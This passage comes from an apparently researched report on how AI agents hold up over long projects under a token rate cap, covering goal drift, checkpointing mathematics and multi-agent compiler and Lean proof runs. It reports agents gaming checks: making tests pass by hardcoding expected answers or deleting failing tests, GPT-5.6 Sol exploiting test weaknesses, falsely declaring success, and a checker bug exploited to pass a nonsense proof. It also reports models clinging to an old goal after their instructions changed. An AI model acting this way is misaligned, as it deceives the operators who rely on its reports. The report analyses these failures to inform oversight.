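The newer models then took over a fund from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini generally moved even further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Claude and Gemini usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. When GPT-4o mini had switched goals along the way, after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 fully returned to the assigned goal every time. The others generally invested new money correctly but left the old shares in place.

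These results suggest that if an operator gives a slowed agent's files to a newer model, the new model might continue the drift even if it would not have drifted on its own. On the insurance project, the new model might write every new module correctly but leave in place two years of code that only looks right. An explicit instruction to review the old work might help, since GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when it was told that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve the goal.

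A model's own history can have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote their instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. An agent on a long project needs to be able to switch too, because the client may change a requirement in the third year.

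Inherited drift was weaker in a second setting, where the agent decided the order of patients in an emergency room queue. It was told to put insured patients first, while staff messages and patient deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Every newer model except Qwen3 largely recovered after taking over from GPT-4o mini under this pressure. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund, and the agent has fewer old decisions to undo, so this result may be less relevant to large projects.

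### How far the evidence for less drift reaches

Newer models clearly drift less on the original test, but the test had become too easy. Arike and colleagues had already advised against using it to compare future models, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet hardly drifted. The test is also very short. At roughly 1,400 tokens per quarter, as in the 2025 experiment, ten runs of 30 quarters total about 420,000 tokens. If drift is equally likely at every step, ten runs without drift can't rule out (at 95% confidence) that a model drifts on average once every 140,000 tokens, or once every four hours for the slowed agent.

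That is an upper limit, and the true rate is probably far lower, especially without constant pressure to change goals. But the experiments can't distinguish a model that drifts once a month from one that never drifts. They also involved only two goals, with a fairly clear right answer at every step. Drift is harder to recognise in real projects, because cutting a corner can be a sensible compromise or the start of pursuing a different goal.

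### Drift and cheating among several agents

A large project may involve many agents that read one another's work, so drift in one could affect the rest. Menon and colleagues tested only handovers from one agent to another, but they recommend closely monitoring agents' context when several work on a long task.

Cheating might spread in the same way. If one agent on the insurance project makes a test pass by copying the expected answer into the code, other agents might see that this works and do the same in their own modules. Catching the cheat might not stop it from spreading if other agents can still read the record of it.

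### Useful work and activity

An agent that has drifted from its goal keeps writing code, running tests and filling in its log at the same pace, so its token count looks the same as before. But its total work stops growing, because total work includes only what the agent usefully completes.

Suppose an agent has a constant chance of drifting per token, drifts after 100 million tokens on average and never returns to its goal. If it produces N tokens in all, the expected number that serve the original goal is

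100 million × (1 − e^(−N / 100 million))

After one year, about 96 million of the slowed agent's 316 million tokens serve the goal. After three years, it has produced almost 950 million tokens, but only about 100 million of them serve the goal. A faster agent would reach the same limit on useful tokens sooner.

The 100 million figure is invented, and real drift is rarely so complete. An agent that has started aiming to pass tests will still write a lot of sound code, so some of its later work remains useful. It may also reduce the total by doing damage, for example by rewriting a correct module to satisfy a faulty test. An agent that breaks down completely, like the one that reported its daily fee to the FBI, gives its operator an obvious reason to step in. The AutoVend agents that restocked, reordered and corrected the same mistake every few days would be harder to spot from their activity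 alone.

A drifted agent's actions still matter to a regulator because, although the client loses the work, the agent is running at its full permitted rate and can still spend money, send messages and change software. Drift therefore limits a slowed agent's usefulness much more than its effect on the world. Reducing drift also carries risks. As Menon and colleagues point out, agents' difficulty in keeping to a goal over long contexts currently limits the risk from deceptive agents, and a model that resists drift might also resist correction.

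## Extending work with checkpoints, checks and fresh starts

An agent that drifts or breaks down after a few weeks can still contribute to a project of several years, as long as the harness keeps its sound work and discards the rest. A checkpoint is a saved and checked state from which work can resume after a failure. On the insurance project, an agent could finish one module, compare its output with the old software's, save the module and hand over to a fresh copy with an empty context window. Each agent then only has to work from one checkpoint to the next, so the project can be far longer than any agent's horizon.

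### What checkpoints save

Let S(x) be the chance that an agent finishes x hours of work without a fatal error, measured in human working time as on the curves fitted to METR's data. Suppose a project takes L hours and nobody can tell until the end whether it worked. Each attempt costs L hours and succeeds with probability S(L), so the expected work is

L / S(L)

Now divide the project into segments of s hours with a check after each. When a segment fails, the agent repeats only that segment, at an average cost of s/S(s) hours. There are L/s segments, so the expected work is

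L / S(s)

The chance of success now depends on segment length instead of project length. The table shows the results of both formulas for a 2,000-hour project (about a working year) and an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours.

| Hazard | Restarting from scratch | Checked four-hour segments |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | about 10^41 hours | 2,400 hours |
| Falling (Weibull shape 0.6) | 6×10^8 hours | 2,700 hours |

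The slowed agent takes about 42 minutes to do an hour of human work, if it needs as many tokens as a person would think in that hour. If it restarted the project from scratch after each failure, it would take some 45,000 years to finish, even with the falling hazard. With checked segments, it would finish in ten or eleven weeks. Horizons would take about two more years to reach 2,000 hours at the recent pace of growth, but only agents that have to do the whole project in one attempt would need to wait for that.

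### How often to check

Checks also take work. If each costs c hours, the expected total becomes (1 + c/s) × L / S(s). Frequent checks waste time on checking, and rare ones waste time on long segments that fail. With a constant hazard and a horizon of T hours, the best segment length is roughly

s ≈ √(c × T / ln 2)

With a 16-hour horizon and checks that take an hour, the best segments last about 4.3 hours and the whole project takes about 3,000 hours. With automatic tests that take five minutes, the best segments last about 80 minutes and the total falls to about 2,250 hours. The best segment length grows roughly with the square root of the checking time, so a check that takes four times as long makes the best segments only about twice as long.

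Supercomputer operators have long used a similar rule to decide how often to save a calculation. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a version for language-model agents and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. They fixed their forecasts before comparing them with results on new data. They correctly predicted which interval would use the fewest resources at every level of checking overhead they tried.

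A fresh start also adds work, because the new agent has to read about what has been done so far. This matters more under a rate cap, since a slowed agent reads no faster than it writes. A four-hour segment comes to about 100,000 tokens, so a handover note of 20,000 tokens adds a fifth to the work. Zhao and colleagues show that in a chain of n steps, total reading grows in proportion to n if each step receives only the results it depends on, but in proportion to n² if each step receives everything that came before. Over 500 segments, handing over the entire history would mean about 250 times as much reading, unless the harness can reuse cached results.

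### Checks that miss errors

The 2,400-hour figure is for checks that never miss an error. Suppose instead that a check passes every sound segment and 1% of faulty ones. With a constant hazard, the odds that a four-hour segment is sound are 5.3 to 1 before the check. A sound segment is 100 times as likely to pass as a faulty one, so the odds after a pass are 530 to 1. Across the project's 500 segments, an average of about 0.9 undetected errors remain, and the chance that there are none is 39%.

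If the check passes 10% of faulty segments, the odds that a passed segment is correct are only 53 to 1. About nine undetected errors then remain in the finished work, and the chance that it has none is below 1 in 10,000. The agent still finishes in about 2,400 hours, or slightly less because it repeats fewer of the faulty segments.

Shorter segments don't solve this, since each contains fewer errors but there are more of them. If m is the share of faulty segments that pass, the expected number of undetected errors approaches

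0.69 × L × m / T

and the segment length drops out. A longer horizon does help here. Doubling it to 32 hours halves the undetected errors, although it saves only 8% of the work. But better checks can achieve the same thing without any improvement in the agent. Two checks that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1%, provided they miss different ones. With checkpoints in place, then, an agent's stamina has little effect on whether the project gets finished, and whether the result is right depends heavily on detection.

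Rahman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from real runs. They think agents fail at long tasks because they rarely catch or reverse an early mistake, not because they make mistakes more often than on short tasks.

People could do some of the checking. The slowed agent finishes a four-hour segment in 2.8 hours, so it completes eight or nine a day. If each takes an hour to review, two people could handle the 60 hours of review a week. The same agent running at 100 tokens per second would need about 15 full-time reviewers.

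### When trying again doesn't help

These figures also assume that every failure is random, so the next attempt may well succeed. METR's repeated runs suggest that an agent often either can do a task or can't. Suppose 25 of the 500 segments are beyond the agent, and it retries each one until an attempt passes the check. If the check misses 1% of errors, this takes 100 attempts per segment on average. The agent spends 10,000 hours on these 25 segments and still gets all of them wrong.

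More attempts make the outcome worse, because each one is another chance for faulty work to pass the check. If the harness stops after ten failures and asks a person for help, only two or three of the 25 segments pass with an error. The check may also miss far more than 1% of faulty attempts if the agent exploits weaknesses in the tests, as METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol doing. A harness for a long project therefore needs a limit on retries as well as a good check.

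### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced the same problem with early computers, whose relays and vacuum tubes often failed. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), the mathematician John von Neumann treated error as "an essential part of the process" and asked how a machine could still carry out a long computation correctly. According to *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025), he guessed that a machine could do this, since animal brains manage it with noisy parts.

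His basic method was to run three copies of a machine on the same input and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability η, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. Three copies that are each wrong 10% of the time give a wrong majority 2.8% of the time. But the component that counts the votes can fail too. If it does so with probability ε, the result is wrong with probability

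ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

A long computation repeats this step many times. If ε is below 1/6, the error settles a little above ε and stays there however long the computation runs. For example, if components fail 8% of the time, the error settles at about 10%. If ε is 1/6 or more, the error climbs towards 50%, which makes the output worthless. *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) cites later work showing that formulas built from noisy three-input gates can compute reliably at any error rate below 1/6.

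Von Neumann's rigorous construction needed components that failed less than 0.73% of the time, and each additional stage of the computation roughly tripled the number of components. He called this impractical and turned to a different design, which carries each signal on a bundle of lines. Ordinary components do the computing, while "restoring organs" regularly bring stray lines back into agreement with the majority. Checkpoints similarly remove errors from an agent's project before the next stage builds on them.

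*Odds Law* (2026) applies the idea to problem-solving, with the quality of the check replacing the quality of the components. As in the example above, the check's quality is measured by how much more likely sound work is to pass than faulty work.

Von Neumann's voting also relied on independent errors, which are hard to get from language models. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) describes copies of one fixed model as "a maximally correlated ensemble". If all copies misread the client's instructions in the same way 5% of the time, adding more votes won't bring the error rate below 5%.

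### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the clearest demonstration with language models. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, for which the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Earlier tests had asked models for the whole solution at once, and success fell to zero soon after five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

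MAKER gives every move to a fresh agent. The agent sees the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returns the next move and the resulting position. The system samples answers until one is three votes ahead of every other. It discards badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, rather than repairing them, because both are signs that the model has become confused. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, the system made every move correctly.

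If a model gives the right answer with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins a vote with margin k with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99% accuracy and a margin of three, the vote picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 moves, so the chance of completing the puzzle is 34%. A margin of four raises that to about 99%. The required margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task would need only a few more votes per step.

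Voting works this well only because the steps are tiny. Two agents producing long sequences of moves will rarely agree on every move, so the number of samples needed rises exponentially with the number of steps per agent. Under Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the million-move puzzle would cost more than 10,000 times as much to solve if each agent made 1,000 moves instead of one, at 99% accuracy per move.

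The errors also had to be nearly independent. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong in both. But in the full run, a few steps were unusually error-prone for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Throwing out malformed and overlong answers clearly reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

The puzzle is also far easier to divide than most projects. Every move has exactly one right answer, the current position contains everything the next agent needs, and the researchers supplied the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a plan) from execution, and they tested only execution. In early experiments, they also let agents vote on how to split up a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. MAKER therefore shows that agents can complete a very long run of steps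 without errors accumulating, but not that they can divide the work on an insurer's software into such steps.

Votes on a move can normally run in parallel, so they add hardly any time. But under a rate cap as Aguirre counts it, agents that contribute to the same output share one allowance, so three votes take three times as long as one. If each vote took 300 tokens (an invented figure), the slowed agent would need three years to solve the puzzle. A model with a hundredth as many active parameters could produce 1,000 tokens per second under the same cap and finish in 11 days. Splitting work into steps that a small model can do could therefore recover much of the speed lost to the cap.

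### Programming in relay

*Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment in which people worked in short turns. The research organisation Ought ran it from September to November 2018. A programmer worked on a mathematical programming problem for ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared document of notes to someone who had not seen the problem. The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

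Each problem got 72 minutes on average, so the relay teams did much worse than expected from these solo times. But some problems got far more time than others, and Goldhaber and Evans did not run a proper comparison. The players were also new to the format and might have improved with practice.

One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the entire ten minutes to read. He made the most progress when the notes included a clear next step he could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Some players began to mark which notes others could skip, and some spent their turns tidying the document. A slowed agent would face the same difficulty, because reading ten pages at 10 tokens per second would take roughly a whole ten-minute turn.

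The longest relay had 41 players and failed, probably because of a bug in one line of code. The bug was still there when the last player took over, because nobody could find it in ten minutes. A website could check the final answer, but nothing checked the code at each handover. The relay had fresh starts without checkpoints, so each player inherited earlier players' mistakes. MAKER, by contrast, decided every move by a vote before the next agent saw it.

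### Whether fresh agents do worse than one persistent agent

A falling hazard seems to count against fresh starts. If an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, replacing it brings back the high risk of the first hours. With a 16-hour horizon and a Weibull shape of 0.6, one agent doing a whole 160-hour task succeeds 6% of the time. If ten fresh agents each do 16 hours of it, all ten succeed only 0.1% of the time.

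That comparison leaves out checks and retries. If the harness checks each 16-hour part and repeats the ones that fail, each part takes two attempts on average and the task takes 320 hours. One agent that restarts the whole task after each failure needs about 2,500 hours. So the objection applies to dividing up work without checking it.

A persistent agent could also use checkpoints, returning to the last one after an error but keeping what it has learned. If its hazard kept falling throughout the 2,000-hour project, it would make about 13 fatal errors, while fresh agents starting every four hours would fail about 176 segments. With perfect checks the difference matters little, because the fresh agents need 2,700 hours and the persistent agent needs at least 2,000. But if checks miss 10% of errors, the fresh agents would leave 17 undetected and the persistent agent one or two.

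How much weight this deserves depends on whether the hazard falls, and METR's data are inconclusive on that. The table compares fresh agents working in four-hour segments under falling, constant and rising hazards. The rising case uses the shape parameter of 1.6 from *Within-task hazards of AI agents*.

| Shape of the hazard | Expected work | Undetected errors if checks miss 1% | If checks miss 10% |
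|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (falling) | 2,700 hours | 1.8 | 17 |
| 1 (constant) | 2,400 hours | 0.9 | 9 |
| 1.6 (rising) | 2,200 hours | 0.4 | 4 |

The number of undetected errors differs by a factor of more than four, although the work differs by less than a quarter. The uncertainty is even greater for very short segments. With a shape of 0.6 and checks that miss 1% of errors, six-minute segments would leave almost seven undetected errors, compared with 1.8 for four-hour segments. Hamilton (2026), who fitted the Weibull curves, estimates that it would take more than 10,000 tasks to tell the curves apart at failure rates as low as 0.01%, so we can't tell from METR's data how reliable agents are on tiny steps.

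A harness does not have to replace the agent at every check. A window of a million tokens holds about ten four-hour segments, so an agent could keep its experience through ten checks before compaction. The harness could start afresh sooner if the agent went off course. Fresh starts also remove the mistakes in an agent's history that make further mistakes more likely, an advantage that the Weibull curves leave out.

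### Work that doesn't divide

Many projects contain stretches that nobody can check halfway. An agent that redesigns how the insurer's software stores claims may work for weeks before there is anything to test. The first formula applies again to such a stretch, and the work required rises steeply with the length of the stretch. The figures below are for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Longest stretch without a check | Expected work, constant hazard | Expected work, shape 0.6 |
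|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 32 hours | 32 hours |
| 40 hours | 226 hours | 133 hours |
| 80 hours | 2,560 hours | 494 hours |
| 160 hours | 164,000 hours | 2,500 hours |

With a constant hazard, a single 160-hour stretch would take the slowed agent 13 years, longer than the rest of a 2,000-hour project. With a shape parameter of 0.6, it would take ten or eleven weeks. An agent's horizon therefore has to match the longest stretch of work that nobody can check, and the total length of the project matters much less. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important problems cannot be split up, or can be split only by a method that is too hard to find.

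Even where a project divides well, going back to a checkpoint may restore the mistake. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents and judged that restoring an agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. When agents responded to a problem, they usually retried or changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. None of these responses fully removed the error.

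Broader controls might have helped. An independent judge that read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed the error in 74% of the runs, and a clear statement of the task and its limits, fixed at the start, could have done so in 67%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls, so the percentages are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a checkpoint should test the plan as well as the latest work.

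Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo what an agent has done outside its own files. Wang and colleagues cite research in which restored agents repeated actions they had already completed, including payments. If the insurance agent issues a payment and is then restored to an earlier checkpoint, its record no longer includes the payment, and it may pay the same claim twice. The harness needs to keep a separate log of such actions that it doesn't roll back when it restores the agent.

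Other errors show up only when the parts are combined. Suppose the agent decides in the first month to store only the current state of each claim. Every module passes its tests until the twentieth month, when the agent builds the module that reopens old claims and needs their history. If the harness has kept all its checkpoints, the agent can write a test for the missing history and run it on the middle checkpoint, then keep halving the range until it finds where the error began. With 500 checkpoints, this takes nine tests. The agent still has to redo every later module that relied on the decision.

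## Agent projects that ran for days or weeks

Several teams have had agents work on one project for much longer than a single session. The longest documented runs of 2026 took up to 24 days, with many agents working at once and passing on results through shared files. One project in the table produced a compiler, which translates programmers' code into instructions for a processor, and the others produced mathematical proofs that a computer can check.

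| Project | Duration | Agents | Lines of code | Human direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 2 weeks | 16 | 100,000 | Tests and harness |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, first run | 11 days | Dozens | 13 million | Occasional remarks on priorities |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, second run | 28.7 hours | 1,000 | About 1.9 million | List of milestones at the start |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 24 days | Dozens | 43.1 million | Staff directed the agents |

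### A compiler and a browser

In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler. gu-log's *Anthropic Sent 16 Claudes to Build a C Compiler* (2026) puts the cost at about $20,000. The agents ran about 2,000 sessions in two weeks, so each agent started afresh roughly every 2.7 hours.

No agent was in charge. InfoQ (2026) reports that an agent claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same one, Git, the software that tracked and combined their changes, forced the second to pick another. An agent that finished a task merged the others' changes into its own copy, uploaded the result and deleted its text file. Carlini let each agent decide what to do next, and some specialised in documentation or code quality.

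He put much of his own effort into the tests, because agents will pursue whatever passes them. According to *Parallel Claude Agents Build Linux-Compiling C Compiler*, the compiler passed 99% of a demanding set of tests made for GCC, an established compiler. The agents also tried to compile the kernel of the Linux operating system. A failed kernel build doesn't show which of the many files caused the failure, so the harness compiled a random selection of files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the result failed, the cause was probably in the files compiled with Claude's compiler, and different agents could look for bugs in different files.

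Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes began to cause regressions, meaning they broke parts of the compiler that had worked before. If an agent breaks about as much as it builds, its total work stops growing. Automatic tests on every change can block regressions, but only in behaviour the tests cover.

Cursor ran a larger experiment in January 2026. Hundreds of agents spent about a week building a web browser and wrote over a million lines of code. Critics dispute whether either program worked.

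### The charge of silent failure

In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) writes that the browser and the compiler "didn't work". He thinks many people who report long unattended runs honestly believe their agents succeeded, and have not noticed that the code is broken. Agents often declare success on a failed task. They may delete a failing test, or write the expected answer into the code to make the test pass. Later tasks build on the error. Gorman calls this "silent failing", and he sees no corroborated evidence that anyone has achieved reliable autonomy over long coding runs.

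Gorman's evidence for hidden faults is mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and reruns the tests. If the tests still pass, they would have missed a real bug of that kind. Gorman says the method usually reveals a high probability of unnoticed faults in such projects, but his post gives no figures. Mutation testing also measures the tests more than the program. If the tests are weak, an operator has little reason to trust the code, but the code may still be correct.

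The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, so his verdict on it is too harsh if it means that the program was useless. But failing 1% of tests is a lot for a finished compiler, since its faults end up in the programs that people build with it. The insurer would have a similar complaint about new software that paid the wrong amount on 1% of claims.

GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and the overlooked mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' study showed that the mechanism he describes exists. It is most dangerous where the tests check little of the work.

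Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, agrees that errors accumulate in long sessions without verification, according to the June 2026 newsletter *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He recommends having the agent check its own work at intervals, because he thinks the newer models can catch their own mistakes. This should work for slips, such as a wrong variable name. It is less likely to work when the agent has misunderstood the task, because the same misunderstanding may affect both the code and the check.

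Newer software projects are faster and more ambitious. The same newsletter cites Anthropic's finding that teams of Claude Mythos agents write large programs three times as fast as a single agent. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* reports that Fable 5.2 has built an operating system from scratch. Neither result shows whether these projects avoid the unnoticed faults that Gorman complains about.

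Coordination between agents is also still hard. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had swarms of agents each build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. The team chose a game because large software projects develop many changing dependencies, which make it much harder for agents to work together.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In August 2026 a team of Claude agents, using an internal Anthropic model, formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which is 129 pages long, in 1995.

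The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The researchers then moved the work to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of the whole project. The graph links each theorem to the smaller statements it relies on, so an agent can look up which unproved statements are ready to work on instead of having to remember the project's state. The failed attempts still supplied about 7% of the lines in the final proof, excluding automatically generated boilerplate.

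People gave the agents little direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says that people wrote none of the mathematics and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally commented on priorities, for example by asking the agents to finish a theorem of Barry Mazur's soon.

The agents followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument, according to Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human project to formalise the theorem (Xena's *FLT*, 2026). The run therefore shows that agents can carry out a very large plan, but it is weaker evidence that they can come up with one.

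They still had to break the plan into about 30,000 statements, and some of these were false. Lean won't accept a proof of a false statement, but agents could waste days trying to write one, so other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove larger ones) because it had argued through a case instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before any agent had written a proof that relied on the lemma. Two days earlier, agents had found a false statement in one branch of the proof, corrected it and completed the branch, all within three hours.

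The agents were bad at estimating how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, and they finished it that evening. They also underestimated some tasks, as when one agent rated a lemma as a few days' work and another noticed that its proof depended on a result that the project had estimated at months. On a slowed project, such errors could lead an agent to put off an easy module for years or promise to finish a difficult one far too soon.

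Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved on the evening of August 17, but it had only checked each proof separately, assuming that the lower-level statements each proof relied on were true. When someone on the team asked whether the whole theorem was done, an agent replied that it was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems from source and built them as a single project. It also ran a second checker, written independently in another programming language, and a tool that compared the final statement with a reference version.

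### The second Fermat run

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, November 2026) reported a second run with 1,000 agents, using an early version of that model. This time the agents had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher to steer them. One agent led and 999 helped. They shared code through Git and used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. They finished in 28.7 hours, using a third as many tokens as the first run and producing a proof a seventh as long.

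Hardware was the main problem in earlier trials. More than half of the runs with 100 agents on a single shared machine had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Martin and colleagues solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine.

This team had a head start. It received a list of 60 statements to prove, including 59 intermediate milestones, along with the definitions used in them and 47 lemmas already proved in the first run. The list gave the agents much of the structure that the first team had to work out. The run therefore doesn't show that newer models can keep track of a project without a special platform. The harness also sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the remaining time, each encouraging it to keep going, so the run is not clean evidence that agents persist on their own.

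### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company formalised the proof of the complete classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which any two can be combined and each can be undone. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof of their classification fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

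People directed more of the work in this project. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, and *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) lists 31 human contributors. The agents started from a blueprint that divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

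The blueprint followed the published literature, which contained mistakes. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy points where the formal proof had to depart from the literature. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu reports that a key claim in a 1986 proof of the theorem was false, and that Axiom worked with the mathematicians Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to repair the gap with a new theorem.

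This is a rare documented case of a long agent project recovering from a faulty plan it inherited. The agents could not build on the false claim because no proof of it would pass Lean's checks. Software tests offer no such protection when the specification is wrong. If the insurer's old manual misstates a rule and the agent writes both the module and its tests from the manual, the tests will pass even though the module is wrong.

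### Why proofs held together better

In a formal proof, later work can't break earlier work without being detected. Each theorem relies only on the statements of the theorems it uses, so an agent can rewrite a theorem's proof without affecting anything that depends on it. If the agent changes a statement, every proof that no longer follows will fail to compile. The parts of a compiler depend on one another in many ways that nobody has written down, so a change to one can alter the behaviour of another while the tests still pass. This difference probably explains much of why the proofs grew to millions of lines while the compiler was already suffering regressions at around 100,000. The models also improved between February and August, and nobody has separated the two effects.

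The Fermat proof, which Anthropic published six weeks before Gorman's post, is also a counterexample to his broadest claim. The proof is code that agents wrote largely on their own over 11 days, and independent checkers accepted all of it. It doesn't rebut what he says about ordinary software, where no checker can certify the whole program against a complete specification.

Proof checkers have limits too. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in a Lean function that cuts up strings of text to make a short, nonsensical proof appear checked. Ilunga stresses that the bug was not a soundness flaw in the kernel, the part of Lean that decides whether a proof is valid. But an agent under pressure to get a proof accepted might find and use such a bug, so there is good reason to run a second checker.

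A checker also can't verify that a theorem's statement means what people intended. This hardly matters for Fermat's Last Theorem, because anyone can read its one-line statement. The classification of finite simple groups leaves more room for error, since its statement depends on correct definitions of 26 exceptional groups and several infinite families. A complete statement of what an insurer's software should do would be longer still, and much of it may exist only in the old code.

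### Code that gets harder to extend

A correct result can still be a poor basis for more work. In the files of the first Fermat proof, about two in five theorem statements repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Anthropic quotes Claude's explanation that the agents proved each theorem in isolation.

These copies are harmless in a proof because Lean checks all of them. In ordinary software, an agent that finds a bug in one copy has to find and fix the others, and a test of one copy doesn't cover the rest. Newer models still repeat code this way. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes advice on what to do when a coding agent repeats existing code instead of merging it. Each copy saves effort now but makes later changes harder, so an agent that keeps extending the same program may get less useful work out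 of each token.

The Fermat proof also gives a measure of upkeep, the work of keeping earlier results valid. Moving from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, with the matching mathematical library, changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% of all files needed individual repair. Lean shows which files no longer compile, but after a similar update the insurer's software might keep running and start rounding some payments differently.

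This decline is not inevitable. The second Fermat run produced a much shorter proof, though it started with some lemmas already available. In November, Axiom also released a 16-million-line library based on the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of about 7,500 pages. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* argues that code this large needs clean abstractions and stable interfaces, so that later proofs can use a definition without knowing how it works inside. The agents on the insurance project would need similar discipline from the first month, even though the effort would seem wasted that early.

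### The same projects at 10 tokens per second

The first Fermat run used about 6 billion output tokens, which the slowed agent would need 19 years to produce. The second used about 2 billion, which would take it a little over six years. Adding agents would not help, because they would all share the same allowance. Aguirre's much higher cap would not have slowed either run, since the first averaged only about 6,000 tokens per second and the second about 19,000.

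The first run produced about six times as many tokens as the three-year insurance project, but dozens of agents shared the work. If there were 60 of them, each produced about 100 million tokens, enough to fill a million-token context window 100 times. The slowed agent produces that many in four months. The run is therefore good evidence that agents can pass a project from window to window many times when a shared record holds its state and a strict checker keeps errors out of it. In the second run, each agent produced only about two windows' worth of text on average, so that run tested coordination much more than endurance.

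A slowed agent working alone would avoid some of these teams' problems. No other agent would be changing the same code, and the lone agent would have less reason to prove the same lemma 300 times. But it would have to use its own tokens for the kind of second opinions that caught so many of the teams' false statements. Running the checker would also use part of its allowance, and a full build of the first Fermat proof takes almost six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores.

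All of these projects finished within a month, so the agents never had to rely on notes more than a few weeks old. At the slowed agent's pace, the last steps of the first Fermat proof would depend on notes from 19 years earlier.

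## What changes when the same work takes more elapsed time

Age alone does not degrade an agent's stored notes, even after 19 years, and a model has exactly the same weights after a pause as before it. Pausing the whole agent can lose a little more. *Long-running agents*, Cloudflare's guide for developers who host agents on its platform, explains that saved state, schedules and checkpoints survive when an agent hibernates or restarts, while variables in working memory and open connections can disappear. This loss happens once per pause, however long the pause lasts, and a harness that saves the agent's state first avoids most of it.

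The world around the agent does change with time. Over the three years of the insurance project, suppliers will raise prices, connected software will change its interfaces, permissions will expire, and the manager who approved the plan may leave. The company hosting the model will probably withdraw it in that time.

### Hazards per step and hazards per day

A rate cap makes an agent take more days to finish the same work, so its permissions are more likely to expire and its model is more likely to be withdrawn before it finishes. The cap does not add to the agent's own mistakes, because those depend on the number of steps it takes.

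Let L be the amount of work in a project and λ the hazard per unit of work. Let h be the hazard per day, meaning the chance that something outside the agent ruins the project that day. If r is now the amount of work the agent does per day, the project takes L/r days. With both hazards constant and independent, the chance of finishing is

S = exp(−λL − hL/r)

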